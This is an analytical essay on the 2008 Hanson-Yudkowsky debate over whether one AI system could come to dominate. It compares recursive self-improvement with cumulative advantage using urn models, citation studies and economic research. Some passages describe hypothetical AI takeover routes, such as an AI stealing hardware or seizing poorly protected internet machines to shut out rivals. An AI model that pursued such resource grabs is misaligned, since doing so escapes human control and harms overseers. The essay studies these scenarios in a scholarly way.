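# Recursive self-improvement and cumulative advantage as causes of dominance by one AI system

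## The 2008 exchange between Hanson and Yudkowsky

Recursive self-improvement occurs when an AI system's improvements make it better at producing further improvements. Cumulative advantage occurs when a competitor's earlier success raises its chance or rate of later success relative to its rivals. Both are given as reasons to expect that one AI system could come to dominate all others. In the comments under a blog post in November 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed whether the two processes are the same, but they did not settle the question there.

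Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who had spent nine years as a computer researcher, wrote the post. The commenter, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and wrote for the same blog, Overcoming Bias. Their posts grew into a debate that lasted weeks. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) republished the posts with both men's comments.

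### Takeoff, local and global

The idea behind the debate goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who imagined a machine that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity (*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, 1965). Good argued that such a machine could design a better one, since designing machines is one of those activities, and that the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

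Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. The debate uses "foom" to mean a very fast takeoff. Yudkowsky used "fast" to mean weeks or hours, and he expected that the resulting system could quickly deliver technology that would take humans decades.

A takeoff is local if one project or system gains most of the new capability, and global if the gains spread across the economy. Yudkowsky (2013) described both in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. In the global version, a view he attributed roughly to Hanson, the first AIs are expensive and do a small part of the world's mental work. As they get cheaper, their share rises and the whole economy grows faster, until output doubles in between a month and a year. In the local version, the first system to get sustained returns from improving itself rewrites its own software, or buys or steals vastly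 more hardware, and is soon clever enough to design and build its own molecular factories.

So Hanson was not sceptical about dramatic change. Yudkowsky wrote in a post of 1 December that most people who rejected his scenario rejected its speed, whereas Hanson rejected its locality. This slightly oversimplified Hanson's view, since he had written the day before that the growth rate was the hardest thing to believe. But his reason concerned locality: the timescale would be so much shorter than the gaps between teams and the time they need to react. If the second team is three months behind and takeoff lasts a week, it is over before that team can begin its own, whereas the same gap matters much less if takeoff lasts ten years.

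### UberTool

Hanson's post of 12 November approaches the question through an imaginary company, but it starts with tools in general. One type of tool "aids" another if people use the first when they improve the second. These relations can form a circle. One of the shortest is a lathe that cuts the parts for better lathes. Where the circles are short and the aid is strong, a set of tools may improve together especially quickly, in what Hanson called a storm of mutual improvement. Such storms usually die down. Hanson thought that at most three in human history had been large and long enough to change the growth rate of the world economy substantially.

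Hanson imagined a venture capitalist receiving a business plan from UberTool Corp. The firm has picked out a set of mutually aiding tools and wants to spend millions on using them to improve one another rapidly. It may sell some minor patents along the way, but it will keep the main improvements to itself and use them to make its own tool developers more productive. It plans to stay hidden until it can "take over the world", by which Hanson meant that its costs would be so low that it could enter and dominate most industries. Because the payoff would be so large, even a tiny probability of success might justify the investment. Hanson asked readers what would convince them that the probability was even that high.

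Yudkowsky answered that the invention would have to be on the order of animal brains, human brains, farming or industry, then added that farming was too low a standard. He would also distrust an UberTool that talked about discounted cash flows, because he thought people who really believed in such a plan would not talk that way.

Hanson wrote two more posts about Douglas Engelbart, the computing pioneer whose team had come closest to trying the UberTool plan and had displaced almost nothing. He argued that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users. Some people worry that a small team of AI minds, or a single mind, will find a way to improve itself rapidly and take over the world. Hanson asked why that scenario is reasonable if UberTool is not.

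This challenge is fair and hard to meet. Anyone who thinks UberTool is hopeless but a runaway AI is plausible has to name a difference between them. Using its tools to improve its tools can't be what sets the AI apart, because UberTool does the same by definition.

### The list of factors

On 16 November Hanson published "Friendliness Factors", in which he considered several firms competing to make the next generation of a product, such as a lawnmower or a mobile phone. He asked what determines the variance in the quality of their products relative to cost, or how much better the best firm will be than the second best, the average or the worst. If the best phone is slightly better than the next, the losers try again next year, but if it is ten times better, they may not be able to compete again. Hanson therefore thought that competitors facing large variance should worry more that the current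 round will be their last.

He ended up with fifteen factors, several of which concern the competitors' resources. The more their resources differ, the more their performance differs. Cumulative advantage is second on the list, and he gives it only one sentence: "The more prior wins help one win again, the more resources vary." It therefore acts through the first factor, because wins bring resources and unequal resources lead to unequal performance. Moving first also helps if some resource costs much less to grab and defend than it is worth. Scores vary more when the effort before scoring is longer or more expensive. In a larger field, the winner beats the average by more but the runner-up by less.

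Only one entry in Hanson's list concerns design, and he called it lumpiness. If quality depends on a few crucial choices, a firm that gets them right can move far ahead of the others, but if it depends on many small choices, firms stay closer together because none of them gets every choice right.

Information mostly narrows the gaps between competitors, because the more they can learn about each other's efforts, the more they copy the best. Shared standards help them do this, because a leaked design is easier to understand if it resembles one's own.

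Law and business arrangements can widen or narrow the gap between firms. Legal barriers may stop firms from sharing standards, information or inputs. Antitrust action may keep a few firms from winning too much. When firms buy inputs from each other, a supplier gains when its customer wins, which narrows the gap. Firms that own large shares in each other, form a cooperative or hold the same values may mind losing less, so they can tolerate more variance, although they may also share more information.

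The remaining factors are about demand. If each competitor can adapt to a different niche, all of them may survive. Success may depend very sensitively on quality, or hardly at all. Users may also want whatever product other users have, whether or not it is the best. These factors fit the stated measure badly because they affect how differences in quality turn into sales and survival, and they can produce a dominant firm with a mediocre product. Hanson seems to have been content to move from variance in quality to variance in success, which is what matters for the question of dominance.

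Hanson also applied the list to history. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of any other on Earth, whereas farming and industry came with much less variance among competitors. He attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily, and took it as a good sign for the future. He advised anyone afraid of a single dominant winner to promote whatever reduces variance, but said that someone who cared mainly about how good the winner was should want more variance.

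### The comment and the reply

Yudkowsky was first irritated by the title. He used "Friendly" to describe an AI's ultimate values and final behaviour, and a mind more powerful than everything around it could be perfectly friendly in that sense. He said the post should have been called "Local vs. Global Takeoff". Hanson apologised and reworded the offending sentence. Yudkowsky then agreed with every factor listed so far and added some of his own.

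One was structure variance, meaning that the more differently the competitors are designed, the more their results will vary. The next was recursivity, which he defined as the speed at which a competitor's output "in some sense, becomes a resource input or a variant structure".

In this definition, a resource input is more of what the competitor already works with, such as money, machines or computing power. A firm turns output into resources when it spends its profits on more engineers. A variant structure is a changed design for the competitor itself, such as a better version of an AI's code written by that AI. Taken literally, the definition covers only how soon output is turned into resources or structure. It omits the return from each round and does not mention rivals. Yudkowsky put recursion into mathematical form only two weeks later.

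Yudkowsky then said that most of his own attention went to structure variance, recursivity and "the curve of self-optimization implied in Cumulative Advantage". He thought that these explained why human brains had taken over and Engelbart had not. This is at least the outline of an answer to the UberTool challenge, and it links recursivity to cumulative advantage. But Yudkowsky seems to have read his own subject, self-optimisation, into Hanson's one-line statement of cumulative advantage, which is about wins and resources. That statement would hold even for a firm that spent its winnings on advertising and never improved its product.

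The rest of the comment is about cooperation and control. Competitors share more information, he suggested, if they share values and think in terms of smooth payoffs, and less if they think in terms of reaching the Holy Grail first. This was why he expected Engelbart to share the mouse with fellow scientists more readily than AI projects with different values would cooperate. He listed four things that other people tended to stress:

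- outside efforts to cap power or market share
- competitors' lack of ambition to get ahead
- binding agreements to divide the proceeds
- the tendency of successful competitors to split and diversify

A separate comment added competition for resources to the argument. Several actors can use the same good design unless patents prevent it, but an AI that took over every badly protected machine on the internet might then keep rival AIs from using that computing power.

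Hanson replied that he had edited the list to include many of the suggestions. He was "not sure" that he understood recursivity, and he wrote, "I don't see that AIs have more cumulative advantage than human tool teams". He also suspected that cumulative advantage would be better broken into components, but he did not name them.

Hanson's remark about tool teams returns to his UberTool example. A human team that builds tools for building tools also turns its gains into further gains, so Hanson saw nothing here to set an AI apart. But this does not fully answer Yudkowsky's comment, which had offered recursivity alongside cumulative advantage. Hanson addressed only cumulative advantage and admitted that the other term was unclear to him. If recursivity is something different, an AI could have no more cumulative advantage than a tool team and still differ from it in the way Yudkowsky cared about.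 Hanson had little to work with, though, because the definition he was given was qualified with "in some sense".

The list now has entries very similar to some of Yudkowsky's suggestions, such as antitrust and shared values, but no entry for structure variance or recursivity.

### Under one percent or over ten

Two days later, on 18 November, Hanson summarized where he and Yudkowsky agreed and disagreed. Both thought that machine intelligence would have an almost unprecedented impact, that it would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that some people should be working on how to make it friendly. They differed modestly over which kind would come first. Hanson expected emulations, which are computer models of real human brains, while Yudkowsky expected AI that programmers had coded directly. Hanson traced this disagreement to a difference in method. He relied on concepts from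 the study of economic growth, which many researchers had tried out on many cases, and Yudkowsky relied on concepts he had largely developed himself.

Hanson thought he and Yudkowsky disagreed most about how likely a single hand-coded AI was to go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put the chance at less than 1% and wrote that Yudkowsky "seems to put it as over 10%".

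Only the first of these figures comes from the person who held the view. In the reply that the book prints, Yudkowsky credited Good, not himself, with the idea of an intelligence explosion, and neither confirmed nor corrected the second figure. Both figures also refer to an event narrower than dominance by one AI, in which a single hand-coded system rises without warning. They don't cover a slower takeoff that a single project still won, or one that began with an emulated brain.

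## What cumulative advantage is

Sociologists had been studying cumulative advantage for forty years by the time Hanson mentioned it in one sentence. In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), Robert K. Merton drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates in the United States. The laureates repeatedly said that famous scientists get too much credit for their work and unknown scientists too little. The pattern was clearest when two scientists had written a paper together or made the same discovery independently. Merton named it the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving to those who already have and taking from those who have not.

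One of his examples concerns the physicist Lord Rayleigh. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science once rejected a manuscript of Rayleigh's that was missing his name, because they thought it was the work of a crank. When the committee learned who had written it, they found merits in it after all.

Merton also claimed that recognition turns into resources, because an honoured scientist gets better facilities for the next piece of work. This is why unfairness in credit can build on itself. He saw the same "principle of cumulative advantage" among universities. Centres of proven excellence receive more money, and their prestige draws the most promising students, so the rich get richer at a rate that makes the poor relatively poorer. Six American universities had awarded 22% of the country's doctorates in the physical and biological sciences but had trained 69% of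 the PhDs who later won Nobel prizes.

Figures like these are weaker evidence of cumulative advantage than they look, because they could be just as lopsided if the six universities had simply admitted the ablest students every year. A case in Merton's *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988) has the same problem. The geneticists R. C. Lewontin and J. L. Hubby published two joint papers back to back, each as first author of one. Lewontin's was cited about 525 times and Hubby's about 310, which they attributed to Lewontin's being better known among population geneticists. But Hubby's paper described a method and Lewontin's gave the results of applying it to natural populations, and readers might have cited the results more often whoever's name came first.

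By 1988 Merton had defined cumulative advantage as a process in which initial advantages bring further ones, so that gaps widen "until dampened by countervailing processes". He also warned against assuming that growth that is exponential over a limited range will stay exponential.

### Growth that depends on the present level

As the term spread, it took on several meanings. In a 2006 review, Thomas DiPrete and Gregory Eirich separated a strict sense, in which growth depends on the level already reached, as with compound interest, from looser ones. In a common looser sense, the gap widens because a fixed attribute, such as social class, keeps giving one side an advantage. If one scientist publishes five papers a year because her university is rich, and another publishes three because his is poor, the gap grows by two papers a year, but her earlier papers don't help her produce later ones.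 The two processes can look alike to an outside observer for a long time.

Even cumulative advantage in the strict sense does not guarantee that a leader's relative lead grows. If two firms worth 200 and 100 both grow by 10% a year, the difference between them doubles in a little over seven years, but the larger firm is still worth exactly twice as much. For the poor to become relatively poorer, in Merton's phrase, the leader must grow at a higher percentage rate.

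Bask and Bask (2015), in *Cumulative (Dis)Advantage and the Matthew Effect in Life-Course Analysis*, reserve "cumulative advantage" for one person's rising path and use "Matthew mechanism" when people's paths diverge. Neither implies the other. For example, two people can both be rising while the one behind catches up. To detect divergence, they propose the Lyapunov exponent, which measures the average rate at which a process enlarges a very small initial difference. A positive value means that people who start nearly equal drift apart. Dominance involves divergence between rivals, so the comparative meaning matters for Hanson's list, whatever it is called.

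### Price's citations

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science at Yale, turned the idea into a working model in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976). His main test case was citations. He assumed that new citations are distributed evenly across all earlier successes, and he counted a paper's publication as its first success. A paper with 19 citations has 20 successes, so it attracts new citations at twice the rate of a paper with 9 citations, which has 10.

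Under this rule, the number of papers with n citations falls off as a power of n. Price expected an exponent of about 3 for citations gathered over a single year, and a computer count of almost 1.9 million papers in the 1967 citation index gave 3.2. This fit cannot establish the mechanism, however, because differences in quality alone can produce an equally skewed distribution.

Price also noticed that his process was too slow to explain the biggest successes. Each citation a paper already had brought about 0.07 new ones a year, so a paper needed about 14 citations before it could expect one more each year. The most cited paper of the time, by Oliver Lowry and colleagues, had collected 29,655 citations between 1961 and 1972, against 6,281 for the runner-up. It could not have reached that total from nothing at the rate Price described. He concluded that a first burst of citations, as other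 scientists assess a new paper, usually determines how it is cited later, and he took the size of the burst as a measure of quality. On this account, cumulative advantage enlarges an early difference between papers that has another cause.

### An urn with two competitors

In Price's simplest version, each paper has its own urn, and he left out any penalty for failure because a paper that nobody cites this month has lost nothing. An older model, named after the mathematician George Pólya, better fits competition for dominance, where one side's win is the other's loss.

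An urn holds one red ball and one blue ball, one for each competitor. In every round, someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour, and the colour drawn wins the round. Each colour has a 1/2 chance of winning the first round. If red wins, two of the three balls are red, so red has a 2/3 chance of winning the second. The chance that red wins both rounds is therefore 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3. Blue also has a 1/3 chance of winning both, which leaves 1/3 for one win each. After any number of rounds, every possible split of the wins is equally likely.

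Over a long run, red's share settles at a random value, which can be anywhere between zero and one. One competitor ends up with more than 90% of the balls in a fifth of cases, and more than 99% in one case in fifty. The larger share averages 75%. With ten competitors instead of two, the largest share averages only about 29%.

The shares settle because each new ball is a smaller fraction of the total. When the urn holds 1,000 balls, another one shifts the shares by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so a lead gained through early luck tends to last. On average, though, the leader's share does not grow. A competitor with 60% of the balls has a 60% chance of winning the next round, so its expected share remains 60%.

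A leader may benefit more or less than this from its past wins. The usual way to allow for that is to make the chance of winning proportional to the number of balls raised to some power g. If red has R balls and blue has B, red's chance is

R^g / (R^g + B^g).

The simple urn is the case g = 1. Other values lead to very different outcomes.

| g | Leader's next chance at 2 balls to 1 | Leader's next chance at 80 balls to 20 | Long run |
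| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 59% | 67% | shares even out |
| 1 | 67% | 80% | shares settle at a random value |
| 2 | 80% | 94% | one side takes all later wins |

The column for 80 balls to 20 shows why. With g at 0.5, a leader that holds 80% of the balls wins only 67% of the time, so its share tends to fall until the two are level. With g at 2, the same leader wins 94% of the time and its share rises. In general, red's odds of winning the next round are (R/B)^g. When red is ahead, these odds are lower than R/B if g is below 1 and higher if g is above 1.

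For g above 1, one colour eventually wins every remaining round, which is a stronger result than its share approaching 100%. Suppose blue is stuck on one ball while red has n. Blue's chance of winning the next round is then about 1/n^g. Over all future rounds, these chances add up to a finite total only if g is above 1, and a finite total means that blue wins only a limited number of times. At g = 2, whichever colour wins the first round has a 54% chance of winning every later round, compared with zero at g = 1.

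Hanson's statement that prior wins help one win again is true in all three rows of the table. At g = 0.5, the leader still has better than even odds. So one can agree that AI projects have cumulative advantage and still expect them to end up level. Whether they do depends on how strongly the advantage grows with the lead.

Now suppose red is of higher quality, so that each red ball is 10% likelier to come out than a blue one. At g = 0.5, red ends with about 55% of the balls. At g = 1, red's share approaches 100%, but extremely slowly. Ignoring luck in the early draws, a million wins would put red ahead by only about 3.5 to 1. At g = 2, quality may not decide the contest, because blue can win a few early rounds by chance and then take everything.

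The urn gains one ball a round whether g is 0.5, 1 or 2, so after 1,000 rounds it holds 1,002 balls in each case. The exponent affects who gets the wins but not how fast they come, so one competitor can take every win without anything accelerating.

Real values of g are hard to find. Hawoong Jeong, Zoltán Néda and Albert-László Barabási estimated g for four growing networks in *Measuring Preferential Attachment in Evolving Networks* (2003). In scientific citations and on the internet, new links arrived roughly in proportion to existing ones, which puts g near 1. In collaborations between film actors and between scientists, g was below 1, so none of the four networks had the runaway form. Papers and film actors are not firms, however, and these networks keep admitting newcomers, unlike the two-colour urn.

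### What a win buys

Hanson suspected that it would be better to break cumulative advantage into components. Candidates include money for the next round, learning by doing, reputation, network effects, data and talent. It helps to ask whether each one makes the winner better at producing or only gives it better access to customers, funds or attention.

Learning by doing is the clearest example of better production. A factory that has built a thousand aircraft usually builds the next one with less labour than one that has built ten. People learn in a similar way. *Cumulative Advantage in the Skill Development of STEM Graduate Students*, by Feldon, Maher and colleagues, describes small differences in initial skill that compound into growing gaps, and offers evidence of a similar pattern among science and engineering students.

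Reputation is at the other end of the range. Rayleigh's manuscript did not change when the committee learned he had written it. His reputation can help him publish his next paper, but it does not make that paper better.

Network effects also work mainly through access, though not entirely, because users of a larger network do get something better. A telephone becomes more useful as more people own one, so the network with the most subscribers attracts new ones. But the company has not become better at making telephones, and a rival with a better handset may still fail to sell it.

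Data can improve production directly. A search engine with more users records more clicks and can use them to rank pages better. How much this matters depends on how quickly extra data stops helping and on whether rivals can get similar data elsewhere.

Money and talent can increase a firm's ability, but they don't always do so. Money improves what a firm makes only if the firm spends it on something like research. When a scientist moves to the leading laboratory, part of that laboratory's gain may be another's loss. But good colleagues also train each other. Merton reported that 34 of 55 American laureates had worked as young men under other Nobel prize winners, and the laureates said that they had learned there how to recognise an important problem. If they were right about where they learned this, working there increased their ability.

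The distinction bears on recursion, which needs the gain to reach the means of production.

### Random early success

To test whether success breeds success, researchers have to separate the effect of earlier success from the effect of merit. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts did this with an online music market in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 participants, who could listen to, rate and download them. Some participants could not see what others had done. The rest entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they could see how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds started with the same songs and no downloads.

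When participants could see the download counts, popular songs became more popular and unpopular songs less so. The outcome also became harder to predict, since different songs succeeded in different worlds. Both effects grew when the researchers listed the songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them over a grid. The best songs, as judged by participants who had seen no counts, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but the songs in between could finish almost anywhere. One song that ranked 26th on that measure finished first in one world and 40th in another.

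The songs never changed, so this was an advantage in access alone. Salganik and Watts tested its strength in a later experiment with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), by inverting the popularity ranking partway through. For most songs, the false popularity became real, but the very best songs recovered in the long run. Participants also downloaded fewer songs overall.

Arnout van de Rijt and colleagues studied the question outside the laboratory in *Field Experiments of Success-Breeds-Success Dynamics* (2014), giving out early success at random in four settings. They donated to half of 200 new projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, gave good ratings to product reviews, gave awards to productive Wikipedia editors, and added signatures to online petitions. In all four settings, the chosen recipients did better afterwards than the control group.

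However, a larger gift did not bring much greater later success than a small one, which is the result that matters most for dominance. The first success made a clear difference and further success added little. This resembles an urn with g below 1 more than one with g above 1, although the researchers did not estimate an exponent. When van de Rijt and others repeated the petition test with 400 petitions, early signatures again led to more later ones, but only slightly more.

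The effect may differ when the stakes are larger. In *The Matthew Effect in Science Funding* (2018), Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and van de Rijt studied a Dutch grant programme for recent PhDs. They used review scores to compare applicants just above the funding line with those just below it, whose proposals were almost equally good. Over the following eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much research money, a difference of about €180,000.

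Bol and colleagues found no evidence that the winners owed this to better work done with the first grant. Having won one grant seemed to be an asset in itself when applying for another. Part of the gap also arose because the losers applied less often afterwards. The first grant therefore seems to have helped winners get further grants mostly through access and persistence, rather than by paying for better science. *Early-Career Setback and Future Career Impact* (2019), by Yang Wang, Benjamin Jones and Dashun Wang, points the same way. It compared narrow winners and narrow losers of grants from the US National Institutes of Health. The losers were more likely to drop out of the system, but those who stayed later published work with more impact than the winners did.

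It is also unclear how long a success keeps helping. In the urn model, a win from the first round counts as much as a win from the last. In a dispute over voting for the NBA's All-Star basketball games, Peter McMahan and Eran Shor criticised an earlier finding that past selection biases later votes. Biegert, Kühhirt and Van Lancker (2026), in *There Is Cumulative Status Bias and Status Entrenchment in NBA Awards*, replied that the critics had looked only at accumulated status and ignored the status players had just gained. If recent wins count for more than old ones, a leader that stops winning can lose its advantage sooner than it would in the urn model.

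### Increasing dominance

Unlike songs and petitions, a firm that falls behind can respond by cutting prices, spending more on research or copying the leader. Economists have therefore asked when a leader will extend its lead over a rival that responds.

In *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing* (1994), Luís Cabral and Michael Riordan studied two firms whose unit costs fall as they sell more. Buyers with differing tastes arrive one at a time, and the firms compete for each of them on price. Cabral and Riordan call it "increasing dominance" when the leading firm is more likely to make the next sale. In a stronger form, the leader's chance of making that sale also rises as its lead grows. The pure urn has both properties by construction for any g above zero. When firms set their own prices, both properties have to be proved, because the follower has a motive to sell cheaply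 now to lower its own costs.

Cabral and Riordan showed that both properties hold if the firms care very little about future profits or care about them almost as much as about present ones. Between these extremes, they constructed cases where both fail. Even where both hold, the advantage is limited because costs in their model stop falling after a certain number of sales. A follower that keeps selling eventually reaches the same minimum cost, and the leader's greater experience then no longer gives it lower costs.

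Susan Athey and Armin Schmutzler treated the problem more generally in *Investment and Market Dominance* (2001), with research, learning by doing and network effects as special cases. A firm with lower costs sells more units, so it gains more than its rival from saving another euro on each unit and has more reason to invest. Its investment takes sales from the rival, which then has less reason to invest, so under these conditions an initial lead grows.

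They also named conditions that can reverse this. The laggard may get more from each euro it invests, for instance because copying a known solution is cheaper than finding a new one. A laggard that looks far enough ahead may also accept losses now for a better position later. Patience can therefore help the leader, as in Cabral and Riordan's market, or the laggard, as in Athey and Schmutzler's, so a learning curve alone is not enough to infer dominance.

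Spillovers, gains that reach rivals, weaken a lead further. Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow measured them for memory chips in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (1994), using data on seven generations of chips from 1974 to 1992. Costs fell by about 20% with each doubling of cumulative output. A firm learned three times as much from making another chip itself as from a chip that another firm made. This favored the leader, but if its rivals together made more than three times as many chips as it did, it would learn more from their output than from its own. Irwin and Klenow also found that little of the learning carried over from one generation of chips to the next, so even a firm with long experience of making one chip had to learn most of what it needed for the next one anew.

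## What Yudkowsky meant by recursivity

Unlike cumulative advantage, recursivity had no research behind it in 2008, only one hedged sentence in a blog comment. Yudkowsky spent much of the next three weeks explaining it, and its meaning shifted. On 16 November it meant the speed at which a competitor's output becomes a resource or a change in its own design. On 25 November it meant depth, or how close a change comes to the processes that do the thinking. By 1 December it meant a change in the form of a growth equation, which he illustrated at length on 5 December. A loop can be fast without being deep, or deep without producing much growth, so anyone who says that AI is recursive and human toolmaking is not needs to specify which meaning they intend.

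### Five sources of discontinuity

Yudkowsky wanted to explain why a self-improving mind might advance in jumps. He named five possible causes, three in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008) and two the following day.

In a cascade, one development opens the way to a different one. Farming kept people in one place, which led to repeated trade, then to records of debts, and then to writing. A cascade can happen without the underlying search speeding up, because a search at a constant pace can still reach a series of easy steps, each leading to the next.

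A cycle is a cascade in which the same transformation repeats regularly and its output returns as its input, as when a farmer plants part of each harvest.

An insight is a piece of knowledge that makes many kinds of problems easier to solve, as calculus did in physics. Insights often lead to other insights, but they don't cycle, because nobody can repeat what Newton did and get a calculus that is twice as powerful.

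At this point, Yudkowsky used "recursion" to mean a mind redesigning the machinery it thinks with. He thought it was probably the hardest part of the topic, because people have so little experience of rewiring their own brains.

Yudkowsky used "magic" to mean feats that a less capable mind could not have thought of in advance. Victorians imagining the future might have described flying machines, but hardly nanotechnology. A mind smarter than ours might likewise find bigger improvements to itself than we can imagine. This is a reason to expect surprises, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular system is recursive, because nobody can list the surprises beforehand.

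Cycles and recursion are the easiest of the five to confuse. In a cycle, the process stays the same while the amount it works on grows, whereas in recursion the process itself changes. A farmer who replants grain has more grain next year but farms the same way. It would be recursion if eating the grain made the farmer better at breeding grain.

### The pile and the compiler

Yudkowsky's main example of a cycle was the first nuclear reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium that Enrico Fermi's team built at the University of Chicago. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

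Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of the pile. On 2 December 1942, with 57 layers in place, his team drew out the last control rod in steps. The radiation rose and then levelled off after each step, until the team pulled the rod out a final twelve inches. This brought k to 1.0006, and the radiation kept rising. In Yudkowsky's account, the radiation doubled every two minutes and the pile ran for 28 minutes, which implies roughly a 16,000-fold increase.

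At a k of 0.9994, by contrast, a single neutron would have led to a total of about 1,667 neutrons, including itself, before the chain died out. Raising k by about a tenth of a percent would have produced growth with no built-in limit.

The pile also shows what the definition of 16 November left out. At a k of 1.0006, the number of neutrons takes about 1,156 rounds to double. In Fermi's pile each round lasted about a tenth of a second on average, because some neutrons emerge only after a delay. In a post that he and Hanson reprinted, Yudkowsky pointed out that a mass of plutonium that does not depend on the delayed neutrons can double its output in a tenth of a second at the same k, which means each round takes less than a ten-thousandth of a second. Growth requires a k above 1. The speed of the loop determines only how quickly the reaction grows or, if k is below 1, dies out.

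Yudkowsky thought an AI would differ from a nuclear pile in how its improvements followed one another. Fissions are much alike, but a programmer cannot apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice and has to invent a new one each time. Still, he thought that if improvements set off further improvements regularly enough, one could ask about their average multiplication factor.

He applied this to a program that rewrites itself. An optimising compiler translates a program into machine instructions and rearranges them to run faster without changing what the program does. Someone could write such a compiler in the language it compiles and run it on itself. Usually this would speed up the compiler only once, because the faster version would find the same optimisations and produce the same output.

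There is an exception if the compiler normally runs out of time before it has tried everything. A faster version then gets further in the same time. Suppose the first pass makes it 20% faster than the original. On the next pass it does 20% more optimising, so it finds an improvement of 24% instead of 20%. The pass after that gives 24.8%, and the gains approach a ceiling of 25%. Each extra gain is a fifth of the one before, so k is 0.2 and the total is

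1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.2) = 1.25.

The same formula gives the 1,667 neutrons if k is 0.9994. So the compiler does improve its ability to improve itself, but the improvements still stop.

### How deep a change goes

On 25 November Yudkowsky arranged the causes of an achievement, such as a new bridge, in five levels:

- the metacognitive level, which is the process that builds the mind (for humans, natural selection)
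- the cognitive level, which is the brain's own algorithms
- the metaknowledge level, which is knowledge about how to find things out, such as scientific method
- the knowledge level, such as knowing how gravity works
- the object level, which is the particular problem of building the bridge

A change at one level affects everything below it. A stronger steel improves bridges, but a better brain could improve science, knowledge of materials and bridges. Yudkowsky wrote, "A computer mouse isn't recursive enough", because it makes some tasks easier but leaves the brain unchanged. A mouse that raised the user's IQ by a point with every click would be more recursive, because it would improve the brain itself.

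His post of 1 December gave a clearer case. Suppose programmers ask an AI to write a better algorithm than X for storing and retrieving memories. This is an ordinary programming problem at the object level. But if the AI's own memory uses X, the AI can install the new algorithm in itself. The bottom level then becomes the top one, because the AI's solution is now part of the mind that will solve the next problem.

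Hanson had already objected to using the word so narrowly. He commented that many important innovations let people change something they could not usefully change before, and that each one adds to the ways everything else can grow. He asked, "Why reserve that name only for changes to our mental architecture?" Yudkowsky replied six days later that inventing agriculture and using the surplus to support more inventors is different from rewriting one's own source code, and that people should recognise the difference before they argue about whether the results will be similar.

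That is a fair reason to have a separate word. But the depth of recursion doesn't determine the size of its effect. The compiler rewrites its own code and gains 25%. Yudkowsky described Eurisko, a program from the 1980s that could revise its own rules for revising rules, as more recursive than humans or natural selection, but it also stopped making progress. If recursion meant only depth, an AI could be highly recursive and pose no threat to its rivals.

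In the comments under the same post, Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky really believed that computers made office workers only 10% more productive. Yudkowsky replied that what mattered was "reinvestable improvement", the part that goes into better tools for making still better tools. A computer might make a bookkeeper ten times faster without making anyone better at designing computers. This reply was closer to what his argument needed, since it concerned how much of a gain goes into further improvement, regardless of the level at which the gain enters.

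### The substitution rule

The mathematical version first appeared on 1 December. Suppose that a process without feedback produces an amount y that depends only on elapsed time, so that y = F(t). To make the process recursive, replace that equation with

dy/dt = F(y).

The rate of progress now depends on how much progress has already been made. If a bond pays $10 a year and the owner spends the interest, the total paid is $10, $20 and $30 after one, two and three years, so F(t) = mt, where m is 10. If the owner instead uses the interest to buy more bonds, their total value y grows exponentially, following dy/dt = my, where m is now the interest rate.

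Yudkowsky did not believe that anyone could describe a self-improving AI by solving equations like these. He used them to show why past trends might not continue once there is a new feedback loop. Even so, the rule rests on a large unstated assumption, that the same function F can describe first an amount and then a rate. The mathematics does not guarantee this, and the meaning of m also changes, from a number of dollars a year in the first equation to a percentage in the second.

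The choice of bonds also blurs his earlier distinction between cycles and recursion. In November, he had used reinvestment as his example of a cycle, and now he used it as his example of recursion. The new equation describes both money in a savings account and neutrons in a pile, since each grows in proportion to the amount already there. By this standard, a process can be recursive without changing how it works.

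What the rule does to growth depends on the function it starts from.

| Without feedback, y = | With feedback | Solution | Long run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| √t | dy/dt = √y | y = t²/4 | grows for ever, but more slowly than any exponential |
| t | dy/dt = y | y = e^t | grows exponentially |
| t² | dy/dt = y² | y = 1/(1 − t) | becomes infinite at t = 1 |
| e^t | dy/dt = e^y | y = −ln(1 − t) | becomes infinite at t = 1 |

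These solutions start from an amount of 1 in the rows for t and t², and from zero in the other two. (A square-root process at exactly zero could also stay there, so it needs a slight push.)

Yudkowsky told Hanson that the rule does not always produce an explosion, and the first row of the table confirms this. He added that with sublinear returns "the recursified version will be slower than the original", but that is true only at first. At t = 1 the original √t has reached 1 and the recursive version 0.25. They are equal at about t = 2.5, and by t = 100 the original has reached 10 and the recursive version 2,500. The same happens with any sublinear function that starts above zero and never falls. The recursive version's progress then never drops below its initial rate, so it grows at least in proportion to time and must eventually overtake the original. The delay could still matter in practice,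 because if the unit of time is a decade, the square-root process without feedback stays ahead for about 25 years.

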